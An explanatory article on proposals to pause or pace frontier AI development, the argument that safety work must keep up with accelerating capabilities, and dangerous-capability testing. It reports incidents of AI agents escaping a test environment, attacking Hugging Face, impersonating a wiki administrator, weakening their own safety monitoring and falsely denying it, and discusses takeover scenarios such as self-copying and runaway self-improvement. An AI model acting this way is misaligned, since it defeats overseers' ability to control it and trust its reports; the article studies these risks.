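# Keeping AI safety research in step with dangerous capabilities, and when to pause or slow frontier research

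## What it means to slow frontier AI research

Frontier AI research is the work of building the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few companies do most of it, including OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, scientists and campaigners have called for stopping or slowing parts of this work so that safety research can catch up, and in 2026 the heads of several of the companies joined them. The proposals range from delaying a single training run by a few weeks to a worldwide ban with no end date, and people use the word "pause" for many of those in between.

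### Capabilities and alignment

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Unlike a program that only plays chess, a single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. The standard for a frontier model rises as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-4 met it in March 2023, but today's leading models far surpass GPT-4.

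A capability is anything a model can do, and capabilities research aims to let models do more. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and the word also covers research on how to do this. A model's capabilities don't determine whether it is aligned. For example, a model could be expert at breaking into computers but do so only for owners who want their security checked, while a much weaker model might ignore its instructions altogether.

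High-risk capabilities are those that could cause very large harm if someone misused them or if the model itself misdirected them. Hacking is the clearest example. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment attached to the employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) can now find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. In biology, the fear is that a model will help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats that danger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as dependent on the safeguards developers build and how they test them.

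Automated AI research is a less obvious entry on the list, since nobody is hurt when a model writes good training code. The concern is that it could speed up AI development. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain coming from AI itself (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). If AI models build better AI models, which then do the same, the result is recursive self-improvement.

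The last category is action outside human control. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorization. Such a case combines the ability to bypass safeguards with a failure of alignment.

### From pretraining to release

The first stage of training a model is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. The training software sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes a great deal of computing power over a long period. A company can delay a run or stop it partway, and a government could forbid runs above a given size. Stopping at this stage has the widest effect on a particular model, because an untrained model cannot be stolen, misused or used to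 build its successor.

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers can halt this stage and store the pretrained model. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so for some of their training in 2026, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

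Developers and outside assessors test a model during and after training to measure what it can do and whether it behaves as intended. A company can refuse to go further until the results satisfy it. Testing can itself be dangerous, as it was in 2026 when OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company can also suspend a dangerous test.

The next stage, which sometimes begins before testing is complete, is internal deployment, when the company uses the model for its own work, with or without a public release. A stop at this stage can be quite narrow. Lotz reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. The company may still use the model for other things during that period. A rule that covered only public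 releases would miss internal deployment, the stage at which recursive self-improvement would happen.

Releasing a model gives outsiders access to it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit who uses it, switch off particular functions or withdraw it, but if the company publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies. Holding back a release doesn't restrict the company's internal use of the model, and postponing pretraining doesn't restrict models already on sale.

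Whether to publish findings is a separate decision from all of these. A company might cancel a training run and still publish the method that would have made it succeed, which a competitor could then use. Or it might train at full speed and keep the method secret. Some publication helps safety, and part of Amodei's case for Anthropic's strategy is that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone has published them. But if a company publishes a description of how a model found a way into a widely used program, attackers can read it too. Researchers call a risk that arises from the spread of true information an information hazard, and slowing training does not remove it.

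### Pause, slowdown, pacing and a promise to stop

A pause stops a specific activity, such as a training run, until a set date or until a condition is met. In a slowdown, development continues at a lower rate. A company that pauses one project may not slow down overall if its staff move to another. It can also slow down by giving less computing power to capabilities research, without pausing any project.

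Pacing means deliberately choosing when AI of a given ability is built, through rules on one company or on all of them. It is broader than a pause or a slowdown, but may include either. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and proposes that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this.

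A company can also make a conditional commitment to stop, which doesn't stop anything on the day it is made. In a parenthesis in his second essay, from November 2026, Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The value of such a promise depends on who decides whether the condition is met, and in this case Anthropic decides.

These terms were already causing confusion in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a debate that year among people who already thought AI dangerous, sorts the participants into five camps. A "simple pause" would run for a fixed period, such as six months. A "surgical pause" would come just before AI turned dangerous and last about as long as the leading developers' head start allowed. A "regulatory pause" would last until a working oversight agency existed. A fourth camp wanted a total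 stop, and a fifth wanted no pause. David Manheim, who took part, said afterwards that he was most surprised by how misleading the terms had been, and that many opponents had been against something supporters were not proposing.

A later decision by Anthropic is a good test of the definitions. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve weight security and alignment. Customers kept their access to the current models, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The delay applies only to that model's pretraining, and the rest of the company's research and development can continue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

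This pause covers one activity, not AI development as a whole. It has an earliest end date, and Amodei said the company would extend it if safety progress by January fell short. In the same essay, he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has slowed down, because that depends on what its people and computers do in the meantime. Commenters raised the question within hours under a post on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would now spend the same computing power on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Rojas puts the number at more than 100 technical employees, drawn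 from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). The transfer is better evidence of a slowdown than the delay is, because it takes labour away from the stages that could otherwise make up the lost time. Neither fact shows when a stronger Claude would otherwise have appeared. It is probably fairest to say that Anthropic has paused one run and slowed down by an unknown amount.

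### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter was the first call for a pause to attract worldwide attention. It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance.

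The six-month pause requested in the Future of Life Institute's open letter was narrower than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, but no such pause followed. As the six months ran out in September, the institute turned to arguing for regulation in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

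The institute launched its next large campaign on 22 October 2025 with a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In the terms used here, it is a pause with two conditions and no end date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, similarly said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. Other signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice,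 and Prince Harry. The institute later counted 134,015 signatories.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Inquirer, 2026). On 28 July, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published their own collective request, *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number later rose to 1,386. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

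The statement's only request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. The signatories want the option to slow down but, as Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to do so yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. Individual signatories went further in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and the need to coordinate to slow it, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved.

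OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and Anthropic halted some of its own training soon afterwards. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the heads of four leading labs endorsed a slower pace on Saturday 12 September. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

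They were endorsing a three-step plan. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for the other companies. The rest of the plan had no dates or figures. By Sunday, Berkowitz was asking whether the labs would agree on what "slow" meant.

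### Who stands where

The companies' positions have moved closer, but they have not adopted a single policy. Anthropic favours pacing, both voluntary and required by law, but opposes a general pause. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November that developers follow evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Musk and Hassabis have backed the general direction of Amodei's September plan.

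Several critics want much more. Senator Bernie Sanders is pressing for a mandatory pause and a law against the most advanced AI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban. Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, responded to a joint declaration by heads of state by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement (*We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, 2026). Aguirre, the institute's executive director, welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but wanted practical measures to follow (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

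Others object to who would be in charge, or to how little the companies have offered. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf supports regulation and does not trust the industry to police itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz backs some of Amodei's legislative proposals but considers even the best safety practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate".

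The former Trump administration official David Sacks warned that Saturday in September that a slowdown would help America's adversaries. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Berkowitz found no comparable movement for restraint in China at the time.

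## The argument that safety work must keep pace with capabilities

Most proposals for slowing frontier AI rest on an argument with four premises. AI capabilities are improving faster than they used to. A more capable model needs better safeguards. Some of the work on safeguards takes a fixed amount of time, however good the tools. And if a strong enough model fails, people may not be able to undo the damage by adding the missing safeguard afterwards. If all four are true, developers need to finish the safeguards for an ability before any model has it. Faster progress makes that harder, even if safety research also gets faster.

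In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing only for himself, argues more briefly that safety progress takes time, and that people who don't have enough time at each stage of development will fail to make the next stage safe. He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this logic. If they admit that humanity could survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, and still rule out slowing down, then their plan for those scenarios is for humanity to die. How likely such scenarios are depends on the argument's premises.

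### Capabilities are speeding up

Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, sets out much of the early evidence, beginning with public tests. The length of software task that a model can finish about half the time had been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks that take a person four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks.

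According to new internal data from Anthropic, by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also gives every new model the same task of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

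None of these numbers directly measures the speed of AI research. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, and warns that the 52-fold figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left. METR (2026) listed other reasons for caution in July. AI might write more than twice as many lines for the same function, or produce low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

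Staff surveys don't settle it either. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. But METR (2026) had found that a staff survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR (2026) also reported in a February update that developers in an early 2025 experiment took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more by the time of the update, but considered its newer data very weak evidence of how much.

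Some critics rejected the report's larger claim, that AI might soon build its own successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) cites the AI specialist Gary Marcus, who called the claim a "bait and switch" because the evidence was mostly about programming tools under human oversight. It also notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before, and that investors could read its evidence of risk as evidence of technical leadership. Marcus has a point about recursive self-improvement, but the argument for keeping pace requires only that capabilities arrive sooner, even if people are still directing the tools.

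The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their public estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

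METR concludes that progress on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Different choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The link between benchmark scores and broader ability is also uncertain, and models are nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure in public models too. Outsiders cannot check METR's central conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

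The result still surprised specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Unreleased models' scores make it hard to argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed, though Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

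### What is causing the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its training methods, so their growth rates, *c* for compute and *m* for methods, add up. To double the total rate, *m* + *c*, without faster growth in compute, methods have to improve at a rate of 2*m* + *c*, more than twice the old rate. Cotra estimates the required rate at about 2.5 to 3 times the old one, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

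Better methods come from researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain in output takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra's final estimate is a tenfold gain in labour, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. If better models keep raising the labour gain, progress compounds, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

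Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers get faster also has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research compute raises output by about 37% with no extra labour. After allowing for the effect of research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

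Progress is faster on either account, but the cause affects how long the acceleration is likely to last. If AI is the main cause, each new model helps speed up work on the next. If much of the acceleration comes from added computing power, it will last only as long as Anthropic can keep adding more, and a limit on research compute would slow progress considerably. Tadepalli favours such limits for that reason.

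### More capable models need better safeguards

A fault that is tolerable in a weak model may be unacceptable in a strong one. Suppose an AI agent misbehaves seriously in one task out of a million. If companies run ten times as many agents and each failure does ten times the damage, expected harm rises a hundredfold even though the agents are as reliable as before. Developers would have to cut the failure rate to one in a hundred million to keep expected harm where it was.

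Amodei's main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he believes that a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm could have been catastrophic. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

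OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes one incident in which agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. They posed as one of the site's administrators by creating an account with the same name, except for a Cyrillic letter that looks like an "e". A few days after 16 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

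These cases show that a leading developer cannot reliably keep its agents within the limits it sets, and that the failures occur in more than one kind of task. They don't show how common such failures are, because OpenAI chose what to publish and nobody can calculate a rate from 19 cases without knowing how many tasks its agents carried out. The number also depends on when OpenAI discloses cases. Moody writes that the company seems to have known about the wiki many months before it became public.

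The evidence doesn't mean that today's models are already catastrophically dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. Alignment might also improve as models do. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. But better alignment would be enough only if failures became rarer at least as fast as they became more damaging, and the published cases give little reason to count on that.

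### Some safety work cannot be hurried

AI can speed up a piece of work only as much as the slowest part allows, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and the difficulty in cyber defence shifted from finding flaws to patching them. Verification can also be slow. Arms control treaties took decades to build up the infrastructure and trust for it. Even METR's assessment took eleven weeks, during which Anthropic may have made as much progress as it used to make in 22 weeks.

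An example with invented numbers shows how speeding up both capabilities and safety research can leave safety behind. Suppose a dangerous ability is 24 months away and its safeguard takes 18 months to develop. Twelve of those 18 months cannot be shortened, perhaps because engineers have to watch the safeguard work through a year of ordinary use. The safeguard will be ready six months early. Now suppose AI doubles the speed of everything else. The ability arrives in 12 months, but the safeguard takes 15 (the fixed 12 plus half of the remaining six), so it is three months late.

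| Speed-up from AI | Ability arrives (months) | Safeguard ready (months) | Safeguard is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 18 | 6 months early |
| 1.3 times | 18.5 | 16.6 | about 2 months early |
| 1.5 times | 16 | 16 | just in time |
| 2 times | 12 | 15 | 3 months late |
| 3 times | 8 | 14 | 6 months late |

With these numbers, the safeguard is ready in time if the speed-up is no greater than 1.5. METR's range of plausible speed-ups, from 1.3 to 3, includes values above and below 1.5. So even someone who accepted every other assumption in the example couldn't say whether the safeguard would be ready in time.

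The most questionable assumption is that AI can shorten all of the work on the dangerous ability. Training runs take months, and chip factories take years to build. If six of the ability's 24 months were also fixed, doubling the speed of the rest would produce the ability in 15 months, at the same time as the safeguard. The argument therefore holds only if safety work has a larger fixed part than capabilities work. That seems likely where a safeguard depends on legislation, outside auditors or thousands of separate organisations installing a patch, but it is less obvious for research inside one company.

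The example also suggests a simple remedy. Developers could begin the fixed part of the work three months sooner, but only if they anticipate the ability.

### Some failures may be permanent

Safeguards have to come before dangerous capabilities only if some failures leave nobody able to respond. If people could always repair the damage from AI, they could learn from accidents, as they do in most engineering, and society might reasonably accept three months of harm from a safeguard that came three months late in return for faster progress. But a model might copy itself onto computers that its owner cannot reach. In Anthropic's account of recursive self-improvement, the rare misalignment in today's models could grow more frequent and less understood as the models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

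No published incident has come close to this, so the evidence consists of reasoning and forecasts, and the forecasts vary widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects physical constraints to limit self-improvement and argues that current language models lack the understanding of the physical world that general intelligence requires.

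In the debate that Patel hosted, Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Erdil put it at around 20%. An intelligence explosion need not end in disaster, but both men agreed that even a 20% chance of one is high enough for society to need a plan. A fairly small chance of a permanent loss is enough to justify preparing for it.

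### AI can do safety research too

The most common reply to this argument is that models that speed up capabilities research will also speed up safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents tried to close the performance gap between the weak supervisor working alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in around a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

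The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Much alignment work has no such scoring rules. If researchers use a model to assess whether its successor is trustworthy, they need a way to check the assessment that doesn't depend on trusting the model. AI labour is most useful for safety questions whose answers people can verify, and deciding whether an answer is right may be one of the slow parts of the research.

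Carlsmith considers automated alignment research essential, because human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow. In an earlier essay, *AI for AI safety* (2025), he described a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly strengthen safety work but cannot yet overpower humanity, and argued for making the most of it. Slower capabilities progress would extend that period. But he argues that the AIs doing the research would also need enough time. In the toy example with doubled speed, even if AI could do all six compressible months of safety work instantly, the safeguard would still take 12 months and would be ready only on the day the dangerous ability arrived.

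AI labour also helps safety only if companies use it for safety work. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how companies divide their resources. The company estimated that between 13 and 20 July, safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute and AI-driven research took about 12%, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports. Some safety research needs little computing power, so the low share doesn't prove neglect, and the company has since moved researchers to safety work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

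### Safety research needs strong models to study

Another objection is that slowing capabilities would leave safety researchers without the models they need to study. Amodei accepted a version of this in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks the situation is totally different, and calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight.

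If he is right, the objection is now much weaker, because researchers can spend years studying the models they already have. It still partly holds, because some problems appear only above a certain level of ability. Nobody could have watched hundreds of agents coordinate an attack before agents were able to do so, and future models will presumably fail in new ways too. This is a reason to build stronger models in steps, with time to study each one, but it doesn't show that the steps should come as fast as possible.

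### Safety and capability are hard to separate

The argument depends on safety and capability being distinct enough to advance at different rates. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, shows that the two can overlap. Alignment researchers did much to develop it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method made models better at doing what users wanted and also helped turn them into a product.

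Ren, Basart and colleagues tested the overlap more systematically in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of dozens of models a general capability score based on standard benchmarks, then measured how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, including well-known tests of truthfulness and of ethical knowledge. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a larger model, which the paper calls "safetywashing". Not all safety measures improved with capability. More capable models knew more that would help someone build a weapon, for example, so they did worse on that measure. The paper argues that safety research should concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically with capability.

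The models in that study are now old, but the difficulty remains. Anthropic's automated safety experiment scored agents by how well they got a strong model to perform, so success at it could also help make models more capable. The 6% figure has the same weakness, since it depends on which projects the company counts as safety. Some safety work, such as protecting a model's weights from theft or patching a hospital's software, does little to make the next model smarter. A company's total safety spending is therefore a poor guide to whether safety is keeping pace, and progress on particular safeguards is a better one.

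### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general principle of differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002) and developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). The principle is that societies should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defensive systems to be in place before many independent powers had offensive ones.

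The principle is partly an answer to fatalism. Bostrom suspected that unless scientific and technological work effectively stopped, people would eventually develop every important capability that was possible. If so, trying to block a dangerous technology forever is probably futile. But people may still be able to influence when it arrives and whether its safeguards arrive first. Developing the safeguards a few years before the technology, rather than a few years after, could prevent a catastrophe.

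For AI, the principle allows more than one policy. In the toy example, developers could make up the missing three months by delaying the dangerous ability or by finishing the safeguard sooner. Moving staff and computing power from capabilities to safety does some of both. Neither approach requires stopping all AI research. Whether the benefits of delay outweigh its harms depends on what people would do with the time.

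The overlap between safety and capability makes the principle harder to apply, because extra money for "safety" may speed up both. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) considers how technologies affect one another's risks. It distinguishes technologies that make a risky technology safer, technologies that defend against its effects, and substitutes that provide the same benefits with less danger. By that standard, a better method for monitoring agents is a good candidate for extra funding even if it makes agents somewhat more useful, as long as it reduces the risk from them by more than it adds by hastening the arrival of stronger ones.

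## Building and testing dangerous capabilities in order to guard against them

Developers need to know when a model gains a dangerous ability if they are to have safeguards ready beforehand, and ordinary use of the model won't reveal this. Companies train their models to refuse requests for help with hacking or weapons, so a model that refuses may still be able to do the task. Testers therefore switch off the filters, give the model tools and plenty of time, and see how much damage it could do. The result indicates what might happen if someone stole the model's weights or got round its filters, or if the model misbehaved unprompted.

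This work includes measuring what an existing model can do, deliberately training a flaw into a model so that researchers can practise detecting or removing it, and making a model better at a skill such as finding software vulnerabilities so that defenders can fix them before attackers exploit them. Measuring doesn't change the model, and does harm only if researchers lose control of the test or someone misuses the results. The other two produce a new model, which someone could steal or copy. Measuring and improving can also be hard to separate, because a benchmark that automatically scores hacking attempts can serve as a training task for reinforcement learning.

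### A network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into by itself. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from the hardest one so far.

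Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The designers had planted a weak point in earlier ranges for models to find, but they planted none in this one. The models had to gain administrator control of the research part of the network, with no advice on how to do it.

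GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs is a small sample, and if the runs were independent, twelve successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold for much longer. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both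 models.

The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. Automated defences were running, but no security staff were watching, and AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer openings.

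Other features of the test probably made the models look weaker than they are. Zorz notes that a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. When AISI tested Mythos Preview earlier, performance was still rising at the largest budget it tried. A success on a cyber range is therefore much better evidence of a model's abilities than a failure is of its limits. The Astra models can certainly compromise a network like this one, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol might have done so with more time or different instructions.

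AISI ran the test on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched the model, which was early enough for the result to affect the launch safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that it launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. It isn't public whether AISI's result changed those safeguards.

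### Novices in a biology laboratory

A cyber range lets evaluators test the harmful act itself, because hacking happens on a computer. In biology, a model can only advise, and a person has to do the laboratory work. By 2025, frontier models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting experiments, but nobody knew how much the models would help a beginner in the laboratory.

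Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial to test how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. They assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants worked in a physical laboratory on tasks that modelled a longer piece of dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve medicine or help someone make a weapon. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

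The AI models made no significant difference to the main outcome. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. A test of written knowledge alone would therefore have overstated how much these models could help a beginner in 2025.

The trial is less reassuring than it seems, because only about nine people across both groups completed the core tasks, too few to rule out a real effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances. The models were also more than six months old when the results appeared, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Laboratory trials are slow, so companies deciding on safeguards for a new model will usually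 have to rely on a trial of an older one.

### Training flaws into a model

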